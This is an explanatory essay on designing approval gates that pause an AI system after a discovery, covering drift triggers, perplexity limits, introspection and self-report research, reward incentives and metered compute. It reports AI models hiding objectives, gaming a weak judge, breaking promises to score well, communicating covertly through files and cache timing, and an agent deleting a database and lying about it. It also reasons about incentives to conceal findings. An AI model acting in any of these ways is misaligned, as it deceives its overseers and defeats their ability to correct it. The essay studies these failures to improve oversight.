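Machine-learning researchers also have many ways to measure how unfamiliar an input is compared with the data a system learned from. These measures catch many failures, but no one can guarantee that they catch all of them. A further drawback for the approval gate is that unfamiliar inputs and changes in the AI's model of the world can occur separately. If a reagent arrives in an unfamiliar bottle from a new supplier, the input is new but the chemistry is the same. Model splintering can begin when the AI rereads six months of old results, sees a pattern it had missed and adopts a new theory without making any new observation.

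A monitor that looks for unfamiliar input is least likely to catch a discovery in mathematics, because a proof can come entirely from things the system already had. The long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026, for unrelated reasons, had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can recur among points in a plane. Such a monitor would have had little to detect.

To catch a change in the model itself, operators would have to compare the AI's predictions before and after. They could keep a fixed list of questions, such as "Will this compound react at room temperature?", and put them to the AI at the end of every session. For each question $q$ they would calculate how far the AI's probability had moved since people last approved it:

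$$d_q = \left| p_{\text{now}}(q) - p_{\text{approved}}(q) \right|$$

The trigger fires if any $d_q$ exceeds a limit, such as 25 percentage points. It can detect a theory that the AI reached by thought alone, and an unfamiliar bottle doesn't set it off. It misses any subject that isn't on the list, and the laboratory's list would include the filler only if someone had already wondered about it. The AI also supplies the answers, so the comparison relies on it giving its real estimates.

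### What the discovery is about

The size of a discovery is a poor guide to its danger. A minor finding about how to disable a safety interlock should be reviewed sooner than a major one about paint chemistry. Operators could therefore list subjects that always require a stop, such as hazardous materials, weaknesses in security software, and the AI's own training and controls. Such a list can catch the first discovery on a listed subject, which a trigger based on the number of discoveries can't do.

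A list of discoveries that should make the AI stop works only as well as it is written. A list of named poisons would miss the laboratory's discovery, which is dangerous because of what it could help somebody make. An entry broad enough to include it, such as "anything that speeds up a reaction", would stop work in a chemistry laboratory most days.

An online post, *Proposal: labs should precommit to pausing if an AI argues for itself to be improved*, recommends that developers publicly commit to pausing any agentic system that argues for its own improvement, for perhaps four months. The concern is that a misaligned AI that is short of computing power could persuade its developer to scale it up, so that the people who might have stopped it would help it instead. During the pause, the developer would disconnect the system from the internet, prevent it from running code, stop its training,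 guard its weights against theft and audit it for hidden misalignment. If the tools to detect deception did not exist yet, the developer would have to invent them before the pause ended.

According to the post, the plan's main attraction is deterrence. An AI that knows about the commitment has a reason not to argue for its own improvement, whether or not it is misaligned, so the developer may never have to carry out the pause. Deterrence makes sense for persuasion, which a developer wants less of. Applying the same penalty to discoveries would be a drawback, because the developer wants to hear about them. Suppose the laboratory's AI finds that a change to its training would make it better at chemistry. If it expects to be taken offline for four months for mentioning this, it has a reason to leave the finding out of its report.

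The trigger also depends on the word "agentic", which the post doesn't define except to exclude a language model that makes the argument because a user asked for it. That distinction has become hard to draw. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's most recent models. An agent with that job routinely proposes improvements to AI. If the commitment covered such agents, the developer would be pausing constantly, but exempting them would leave out some of the systems best placed to do what the post warns about.

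Four months is also a long time, and the post assumed that the leading developer would be more than four months ahead. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pause in September 2026 lasted less than two weeks and that the company still spoke of a "real competitive cost".

### Measures of overall capability

Developers could also stop the AI when its overall capability becomes too great, regardless of individual discoveries. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a version of this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to loosen those limits over time. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed each threshold. Altman called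 this a high-level idea and said the details would matter a lot.

Their suggested yardstick, to be used with other evaluations, is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The text consists of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words), $w_1$ to $w_N$. For each one, the model gives a probability based on the tokens before it, and the score is an average over all of them:

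$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score zero. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of $e^{0.99}$, or about 2.7, so the model's average uncertainty is equal to that of a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

Pachocki published the scores of OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI started to get groundbreaking results when it began giving open mathematical problems to a model that scored about 0.76. Pachocki expects further leaps between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to stop at an agreed score until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that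 he named no first limit or date.

The argument for using perplexity is that it can warn of abilities nobody has a test for. Ordinary benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, a model can't score much above 93% on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, without cheating, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A threshold near the top of such a test would soon stop distinguishing one model from another. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

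Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered within days. Perplexity depends only on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, it takes no account of the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

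| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the most capable of the four. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also had almost the same perplexity, though their capability scores rose from 130 to 140. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds that the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress in those years came from later training. Pachocki had listed this weakness of the measure himself.

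Kaplan also argues that a limit would change what developers do. They could put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a faulty reward can teach a model to chase scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights a second problem from Kaplan's reply, which is that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

Developers could also cheat on a limit based on pre-training perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite on any text with a Z in it. Under the proposed limit, the model would look harmless. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but subtler ones exist, such as dividing text into tokens in an odd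 way. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit because they expect that people would notice the worst gaming and could then tighten the standard, and because they prefer an incomplete limit to none.

A perplexity limit can't serve as the gate's trigger, though that may be right about the pace of development. Pretraining fixes a model's perplexity, and nothing the model later writes in its notes can change it. The laboratory's AI has the same score before and after its discovery. A limit could help a developer decide which models need an approval gate, or how sensitive to make the other triggers, but it can't determine when a running model should stop.

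Some of Kaplan's alternatives come closer. He would combine capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, embedded outside auditors, and a delay before anyone uses a new model internally to build its successor. Operators could repeat the tests after a discovery, but they would need some other trigger to know that a discovery had been made.

### Many small changes

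An AI can also reach a new theory so gradually that no single step looks like a discovery. Change the laboratory example so that the filler speeds up the reaction only slightly. The AI begins with a 1% probability that the filler is reactive. Each night's batch hardens a little early, a result one and a half times as likely if the filler is reactive as if it is inert, so each night multiplies the odds by 1.5. After $n$ nights they are:

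$$\text{odds}_n = \frac{1}{99} \times 1.5^{\,n}$$

| Night | Probability that the filler is reactive | Change that night (percentage points) | Change since the last approval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – | – |
| 5 | 7% | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 21% | 6 | 20 |
| 9 | 28% | 7 | 27 |
| 12 | 57% | 10 | 56 |
| 19 | 96% | 2 | 95 |

In under three weeks, the AI goes from nearly certain that the filler is inert to nearly certain that it is reactive. No single batch is odd enough to set off a surprise trigger. A trigger that fires when a belief moves 25 points in one night doesn't fire either, because the largest nightly change is about 10 points. But the total change since the last approval passes 25 points on night 9, when the AI still thinks the filler is probably inert and a chemist has time to investigate.

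Yudkowsky's cumulative count would also work here. If the AI adds one note a night and has to stop after ten unvalidated notes, it stops on night 10 whatever the notes contain, even if they are all about broken beakers. Because the count doesn't depend on a list of questions, it can catch a drift on a subject that nobody thought to ask about, but it also raises more false alarms.

Both methods can miss gradual change because each approval resets the comparison. Suppose a chemist glances at the log every second night, sees nothing alarming and approves it. The belief never moves more than about 20 points between approvals, so the 25-point trigger never fires, and the count never gets past two. By night 19 the chemist has approved a new theory of the filler without ever being asked about it. To prevent this, the operators could also compare the AI with the version they first approved for the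 job, which would raise the alarm on night 9 however often the chemist had approved the log. They would have to replace that older baseline occasionally, or the alarm would keep sounding after they had accepted the theory. But they should replace it only after someone has reviewed the whole change since it was set.

A theory can also change many beliefs slightly. If forty answers each move by 5 points, none comes near the limit of 25, although the changes total 200. Adding up the changes would catch this, but the total would also include noise. Language models rarely give the same estimate twice, and if forty answers each vary by 2 points, the total is 80 even on a night when the AI has learned nothing. The operators would need to measure this usual variation first and set a limit on the total well above it.

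None of these sums includes a change that nobody is measuring. Yudkowsky worried about improvements building up in "hidden corners" that the count doesn't cover. He hoped that an inventive AI that understood the purpose of the count would find them and bring them to the programmers. In the laboratory, the AI would tell the chemist that the list has no questions about lamps.

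## Can the AI's own report be relied on?

The AI can tell the chemist that the list has no questions about lamps only if it knows that lamps now matter to its predictions and is disposed to mention this. Even an honest AI will leave things out if it cannot describe its own changes, and an AI that can describe them may have learned that it is rewarded more for staying silent. Most experiments so far have tested whether models are able to report changes in themselves, and current models can report some of them, but not reliably.

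### Noticing that something has changed

A language model produces each word by computing with long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, altered these numbers and asked Anthropic's models whether they noticed. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations when a model read a request about bread and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the pattern while the model was answering whether it detected an injected thought, so he knew the right answer in every trial.

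Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the experiment, noticed and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. It never claimed to notice an injection when there was none. Sometimes it denied noticing anything even though the concept appeared in its answer, as when it said it detected no injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm. The model also knew from the question what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the concept.

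*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Alibaba's Qwen3 claimed to detect an injection in 54% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept no more than 14% of the time at any layer. Three-quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify what it is. Even the detection is a bit suspect, because at one of the better layers, Qwen3 under injection also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands.

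If discoveries work like injected concepts, an AI would be better at stopping when something seems different than at describing the difference. Its description might be a wrong guess, like "apple". The wording of the question matters too. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), an open model's probability of answering "yes" rose only from 0.2% to 0.3% when a concept had been injected. Better prompting made the increase much larger, so a badly worded form could make an AI look as if it had nothing to report.

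Lindsey tested for introspection in a strict sense, and he excluded cases where a model works out its own state by reading what it has written. The chemist has no reason to exclude them, because a report is still good if the laboratory's AI rereads its notes and correctly infers that its view of the filler changed on Tuesday.

### Predicting its own behaviour

It may be enough for a reviewer if the AI can say what it would now do differently. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested this ability by asking models whether a change to a question would change their answer, and then checking. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to an arithmetic problem, and both predicted that their answer would stay the same if a short misleading statement were inserted. With the statement inserted, GPT-5.5 answered 622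 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten.

Raw accuracy can hide this weakness. A model that changes its answer on only 5% of questions will be right 95% of the time if it always predicts no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore compared each model's predictions with a simple rule like this one. The models did modestly better than the rule, and more capable models weren't consistently better at the task. Training improved performance in three families of open models, but they may just have learned more about how language models usually behave, without gaining any special access to themselves.

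The evidence on special access is mixed, according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In some of the experiments it covers, a model given further training to predict its own behaviour appeared to use information that its behaviour alone does not reveal. In others, a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical tracked its internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

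Models' general descriptions of themselves are even less reliable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares what models say about traits such as caution with how they behave. On a trait close to helpfulness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with other language models' ratings of the behaviour, but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same samples. So the laboratory AI's statement that it is as careful as before should count for very little, and a second AI's agreement shouldn't count for much more.

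### Training a model to describe what it has learned

Researchers can also train models to report on themselves. The method closest to what the gate requires comes from *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025). Goel, Kim and colleagues made thousands of altered copies of a model and recorded how each differed from the original. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes an altered copy describe its own alteration.

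In one test, each copy had learned to bring up a particular topic whenever a message started with a secret code. With the adapter attached, copies that were not used to train it described their hidden topics with an average score of 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 when Goel and colleagues simply asked. In another test, each copy had learned a hundred news stories written from one headline, and the adapter recovered the headline with a score of 4.22, compared with 1.00. The second result is encouraging because discoveries, like news stories, are new knowledge.

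But the topic and headline adapters were nearly useless on each other's tasks. An adapter trained to find the secret codes got none of 100 right. To cover discoveries, an adapter would need training examples of the right kind of change, and discoveries are hard to collect in advance.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Introspection Adapters*, using bigger models and more varied examples. They tested their adapter on 56 models that other researchers had trained to misbehave in a particular way and deny it. An AI investigator using the adapter made ten guesses about each model, and at least one was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

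The adapter also produced many false reports. It claimed deliberate underperformance in 33% of answers from two models that did underperform on purpose, and in 16% of answers from models that didn't. Shenoy and colleagues also applied it to a model that had learned 52 ways to exploit flaws in a scoring system. The model reported 16 of them, up from 2 without the adapter, but never mentioned that it was trying to maximise the score. Similarly, a report from the laboratory could list a dozen altered habits and omit the theory that explains them.

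Having a separate model describe an AI's workings might seem safer, but it can make the descriptions less accurate. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what makes a given activation pattern strong in Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 100 would be perfect, a copy of that model scored about 50. Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model of the same size, scored 21, and a Llama model nearly nine times larger scored 34 at best. The AI under review may therefore be the best available source on its own workings, even though its reliability is in question.

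Honesty about objectives seems easier to train. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer 385 simple factual questions both correctly and incorrectly, and then to say truthfully which it had done. The experimenters then gave the original and retrained models tasks with a second objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outsider, and told them to keep it secret. The original model denied the objective every time it was asked. The retrained one scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and false admissions, and it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. It still carried out the secret objectives about as often as before. The objectives were also written in its instructions, whereas the laboratory's AI has to report discoveries that its instructions don't contain.

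### Does written reasoning show how the AI got there?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers could read this text alongside the report. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested how much such text leaves out by adding hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and giving them to twelve open models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the model.

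A cruder keyword count found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Reviewers should therefore ask for the reasoning as well as the finished report. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because Young also found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

An AI's written reasoning may be more reliable when it makes a discovery than when it takes a hint. According to research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer right. A model can take a hint without writing anything down, but it probably can't work out a new theory of catalysis without written reasoning. The same summary describes "performative" reasoning, which continues long after the model has settled on its answer, so pages of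 careful argument may come after the conclusion they appear to support.

### A reporter that learns what people believe

A deeper problem with training an AI to give good reports is that people have to decide which reports are good. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal state may represent the theft even though the predicted video looks fine, and the AI's owners would like to know what that state represents.

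They could train a *reporter*, an extra component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would supply the correct answers in cases where they can tell. Write $z$ for the internal state, $v(z)$ for the video it predicts and $H$ for the conclusion a person draws from a video. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

$$\text{translator: } a = T(z) \qquad\qquad \text{human simulator: } a = H(v(z))$$

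The translator puts what the AI represents about the diamond into words, while the human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and answers accordingly. Their answers agree whenever people judge correctly, so correct training answers can't distinguish them. If people got some training answers wrong, the simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistakes. Training may also favour the simulator if the AI's categories are so unlike human ones that translating them is harder than predicting what a person will think.

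Giving better tools to the people who supply the answers does not solve the problem, because a simulator can learn to predict people with those tools and will still fail wherever they do. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many other training strategies and found a possible counterexample to each. They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so this does not prove that ordinary training would produce a simulator.

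The approval gate faces this problem because no person yet believes a discovery when the AI makes it. Suppose chemists have graded the laboratory's reports for two years and have always marked "the filler is inert" as correct. A reporter that learned to state what chemists believe would keep calling the filler inert even after the AI discovered otherwise. The results from the retrained GPT-4.1 don't show whether training produces this kind of reporter, because a person who read the same instructions could have given the same answers.

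### Looking inside instead of asking

Some checks do not depend on the AI's account. If operators have trained a discovery into the weights, they can compare the activations of the old and new versions on the same text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this with random text unrelated to the training. When software translates the difference on the first few tokens into words, those words often show what the training was about. Investigators can also amplify the difference to make the model write text resembling its training material.

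If a model has just been trained narrowly on catalysis, signs of that training might be detectable even while it processes unrelated text, such as a soup recipe. But after months of training on many subjects, a single theory would be much harder to detect.

If the discovery is only in the AI's notes, reviewers can compare the notes instead. Anything a present-day agent has learned is in its weights, its stored notes or the text of the current session, and its operators can copy all of these. The AI can't withhold the copies, though the operators may have trouble understanding them.

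The standard objection is that a learned world model is a vast structure without labels. It might have ten million nodes joined by a billion weighted links. One link might mean that steel rusts faster near the sea, but it would have no label to show this. A plan would be a list of several thousand node numbers. If the AI revised this structure five times a second, it would make 18,000 changes an hour. On this view, people would need a research project to interpret the model at each pause, and their findings would go out of date soon after the AI resumed.

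One reply is that reviewers only have to understand what changed, and only when a trigger fires. This greatly reduces the work for a discovery about one class of compounds, but much less for an ontology shift, which could alter links everywhere. Another reply is to run the AI's plans forward inside its own world model and look at the predicted outcomes. That works well for anything an instrument measures, such as the temperature of a tank. To check whether somebody gets hurt, though, the reviewers would have to find the nodes that represent this, which is the problem of the diamond again.

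The most ambitious reply is to build the world model from sentences, equations and programs that people can read, and have a language model use it to plan. Sceptics expect the wording to drift into terms only the AI understands as it improves the model, or to carry hidden messages. A complete model might also be too long to read and too slow to use.

These are serious problems for a model of everything, but a laboratory needs a much narrower model. A file of reaction rates and storage rules would be short enough for a chemist to read, and the laboratory could require the AI to add any new theory to the file before planning with it. The language model would still have beliefs encoded in its weights, so a theory missing from the file could influence the plans anyway.

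### What a pause costs the AI

An AI that knows exactly what has changed may still have a reason to leave it out, because the gate makes reporting expensive. Suppose that a pause costs the AI $c = 0.2$ units of reward, that checks catch an unreported change with probability $p = 0.1$, and that being caught brings a penalty $F$. An AI that would otherwise earn $R$ can expect:

$$\text{report: } R - c \qquad\qquad \text{stay silent: } R - pF$$

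The AI does better by reporting only if the expected penalty for not reporting, $pF$, exceeds its loss from the pause, $c$. With $p = 0.1$ and $c = 0.2$, the penalty $F$ must exceed $0.2 / 0.1 = 2$ units, or ten times that loss. This threshold would fall to 0.4 units if the checks caught half of all unreported changes and rise to 20 if they caught one in a hundred.

The possibility of refusal gives the AI more reason to hide discoveries. If one report in twenty leads to a refusal, and the AI loses 10 units of future reward each time, the expected loss from reporting rises by 0.5 units, to 0.7, and the penalty for hiding a discovery has to exceed 7. The AI therefore has most reason to hide the discoveries that reviewers are likely to refuse. Very heavy penalties also have a drawback, since an AI that is unsure whether something counts as a discovery will report it to be safe.

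Language models receive rewards of this kind during training, so the sum describes what training would teach them. They then carry the habit into their work, where nobody scores them.

Operators can also reduce the penalty for reporting. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has tried this. After finishing a task, the model writes a separate account, called a confession, of whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission doesn't reduce the reward for the task. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in and keep what it gained.

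Researchers who trained a model to confess its faults expect it to confess honestly because honesty is usually easier than a convincing lie. In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and a weak AI judge graded both the sentences and the confession. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words. Its confessions still became more accurate, reaching nearly 100%, because even a weak judge can verify an admission that points to the fault.

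The gate could apply the same principle by not counting review time against the AI. If the laboratory's AI has a month to find a coating, a three-day review would extend the deadline by three days, and training would score the project as if the pause had not happened. This would remove the 0.2 units lost to delay, but the AI would still lose the work if approval were refused. Confessions can also leave things out. Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely to fail to confess when they were confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose. A model may also answer honestly without mentioning something nobody thought to ask about.

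### When would an AI accept being stopped?

Penalties work only on an AI that can't avoid them, and Yudkowsky thought that safeguards on a mature AI would have to be ones it accepts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) shows how accepting a stop could be in an AI's own interest. An AI can act at once or wait for a person who will allow the action or switch the AI off. It wants what the person wants but is unsure whether the action has a good value $U$ for them. If the person always decides correctly, the benefit of waiting is:

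$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

Suppose the action is worth 10 units if it is good and −10 if it is bad. An AI that is 70% sure the action is good expects 4 units from acting at once and 7 from waiting, because the person will block the action if it is bad. The gain of 3 units is much larger than a loss of 0.2 from the delay. An AI that is 99% sure expects 9.8 units from acting at once and 9.9 from waiting, so the gain of 0.1 is smaller than the loss from the delay. The laboratory's discovery could make the AI surer of its plans, and so give it less reason to wait, just when the chemist most wants it to stop.

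Builders could try to make the AI accept a pause however confident it is. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines how to design an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down, even though most goals give it a reason to resist. One proposal compensates the AI so that it expects the same value whether or not anyone stops it, which leaves it no reason to prevent a stop but also no reason to keep the stop mechanism working. Such an AI wouldn't hide a discovery to avoid a pause, but it also wouldn't report that the trigger for the pause was broken. If the compensation is slightly too high, the AI has a reason to invent discoveries to get paused.

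### Reports written for the reviewer

Training may also produce a model that aims mainly for high scores. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of the same version on invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

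A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So with more training, the model's honesty depended more on what it thought would score well. The trend varied by task, and these were not the versions OpenAI released.

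Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model at work as a kind of grader, and the gate's reviewers would be graders in the same sense. The 9% is partly reassuring, since a reward-seeking AI might report honestly if it believed that reviewers rewarded honesty and could recognise it. If it believed they could not recognise it, the AI would have reason to write whatever wins approval, and persuasive writing can mislead reviewers who would have caught a plain mistake.

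False reports also occur outside experiments. *Spilling the Beans* cites a 2025 report in The Economic Times that a programming agent from the software company Replit deleted a company's live database and then lied about it when the user asked. A reviewer who had only the agent's word would not have known that the database was gone.

### What should the report contain?

A report is most useful if a reviewer can check it without trusting its author. The laboratory's AI could set out its discovery under five headings:

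| Heading | What the AI writes | How the chemist checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Old claim | The filler is inert at room temperature | Looks it up in the notes saved at the last approval |
| New claim | Under ordinary lamps, the filler speeds up a family of reactions | Asks whether it is definite enough to be wrong |
| Evidence | Every relevant run, including those that don't fit | Compares the list with instrument records that the AI can't edit |
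| Predictions that differ | A lit batch hardens in an hour and a dark one in a day; the old claim gives a day for both | Makes both batches |
| Actions it now favours | Buy two kilograms of the compound and stop using it as filler | Compares them with what the AI chooses in a replay of past decisions |

The evidence is more trustworthy if the AI records it as it goes. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, recommends something similar for scientists, who tell journals that they used AI but not which choices it shaped. A short record kept during the work would let others check those choices. In the laboratory, such a record would also show the runs the AI abandoned, which a later summary could easily omit.

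The differing predictions do the most to get around the problem of the diamond, because the chemist can test them without knowing anything about the AI's internal state. The chemist should use separate instruments and choose at least one of the tests, since an AI that picks them all can avoid the ones its theory would fail. A successful test supports the theory only where the chemist has tested it, and doesn't show that the AI has reported everything else it now believes.

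The list of actions can reveal some of what is missing from the AI's report. If the AI lists two changes to its plans and a replay of past decisions shows twelve, it has either misunderstood itself or left something out. The chemist should find out which before letting it resume.

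## How would computing power and permissions be withheld and returned, and by whom?

While the chemist checks the report, the AI should be able to answer questions about its new theory but not use it. Switching the AI off would prevent both, so the operators have to decide separately about each thing the AI uses to learn or act.

### What stops and what keeps running

| Part of the system | During the review |
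|---|---|
| Training | Stops, so that the theory doesn't enter the weights before anyone has approved it |
| Running copies | All stop except one, which answers the reviewers |
| Notes | The operators save a copy, and the remaining AI can read the notes but not change them |
| Tools and accounts | The operators revoke passwords and purchasing rights and cancel scheduled jobs |
| Network | The AI keeps only a text connection to the reviewers |
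| Laboratory equipment | Ordinary control software brings it to a safe state |

Stopping the AI requires care because many copies may be running. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) mentions that OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid mechanics. If the laboratory runs 20 copies with shared notes and stops only the one that made the discovery, the other 19 will soon read about it and carry on.

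Copies that are supposed to be isolated can also find ways to communicate. In the July 2026 security incident, OpenAI's agents left messages for each other in files on an internal service for software packages. They also reached the internet through that service. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes a stranger channel, in which agents altered data in a processor's cache (its small, fast memory) and communicated by varying how long the data took to load.

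Stopping the model doesn't stop programs it has already started. OpenAI's halt system, Control Room, can withdraw a job's authorisation, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the program behind the job may keep running without further output from the model. In the laboratory, a script the AI wrote in its first week could go on reordering the compound every Monday.

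Stopping physical equipment suddenly may be more dangerous than letting it run. If the operators cut the power halfway through a reaction, they may also cut the cooling. The chemists should therefore write the shutdown procedure in advance and exempt cooling, ventilation and alarms from the approval gate.

Stopping an AI also cannot take back a discovery that has already been shared outside the company. OpenAI's long-running model posted its better training method to a public contest. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries built on it, including one that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 submitted.

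### Computing power that runs out

Computing power is easier to withhold if the AI only gets a little at a time. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes metered computing in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. Whoever governs the hardware grants a licence for a fixed amount of training or running time, and the AI needs new permission once that runs out. To turn the AI off, they only have to withhold the next licence.

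Suppose the laboratory runs 20 copies that each produce 50 tokens a second, or 1,000 in total. A licence for 1.2 million tokens then lasts 20 minutes. But if the AI cut itself down to a single copy, it could stretch the same licence to more than six and a half hours, so the licence should also have a time limit. With $L$ tokens in the licence, a speed of $s$ tokens a second and a time limit $T$, the AI stops at the latest after:

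$$t_{\text{stop}} = \min\!\left(\frac{L}{s},\; T\right)$$

Smaller licences stop the AI sooner but need more renewals. A 60,000-token licence would stop the AI within a minute and need 1,440 renewals a day, too many for a chemist to sign, so software would have to renew it for as long as a person's approval stands. Metering therefore enforces a decision that a person still has to make. It also needs adjusting if the AI discovers a more efficient way to think, since the same licence would then allow more planning.

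During a review, the AI could get a separate token allowance for answering questions. At about 1,000 tokens per answer, 200,000 tokens would cover 200 answers.

Aguirre argues that the relevant chips already contain the hardware features needed for a first version. He points out that phones install only approved software and can become useless to a thief, and that hardware makers lock and unlock features remotely. Someone would still need to build a working licence system for AI chips from these components, issue the licences and defend the system against attack. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says future infrastructure will need kill switches in hardware, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*.

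A company restraining only its own AI can meter the AI's computing power in software. Hardware becomes important when the AI may be able to break into that software, or when a government doesn't trust the company. Aguirre's main concern is the second case. He wants hard legal limits on computing power, enforced partly by metering, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. He also proposes chips that could produce a cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing power that went into a model. A reviewer at the gate could use this proof to check that nobody had trained the AI further between the examination and the restart.

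Control Room already does part of this in software by checking that a job is still authorised when the job requests output from a model. Halting a job can take up to 35 seconds, as Raj explains, because the software running the model stores recent authorisation results instead of checking every time. A job's authorisation continues until somebody withdraws it, so a job that everyone at the company forgot about would keep running, whereas an AI with a metered licence would stop.

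### What should an approval cover?

An approval might allow the AI to use the compound only in the dark, in batches of up to 50 grams, in one particular reactor, until the end of June. The AI would have to ask again before switching the lamps on or moving to a full-sized tank. A general approval such as "the discovery is fine, carry on" permits far more than the chemist has checked.

Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) take the same view in *Discovery Foundation Models*, a design for AI systems that form and test their own theories. They would grant permission for a particular action in a particular setting rather than give an AI one overall level of autonomy. An AI that has proved itself in one laboratory would not automatically get the same authority in another.

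Expiry dates on permissions protect against changes that nobody notices. After an AI is permitted to work with a chemical compound, it will learn other things, the supplier may change the compound's purity, and the chemist who understood the risk may leave. If the permission has an end date, it lapses unless somebody wants it enough to renew it, so nobody has to remember to withdraw it.

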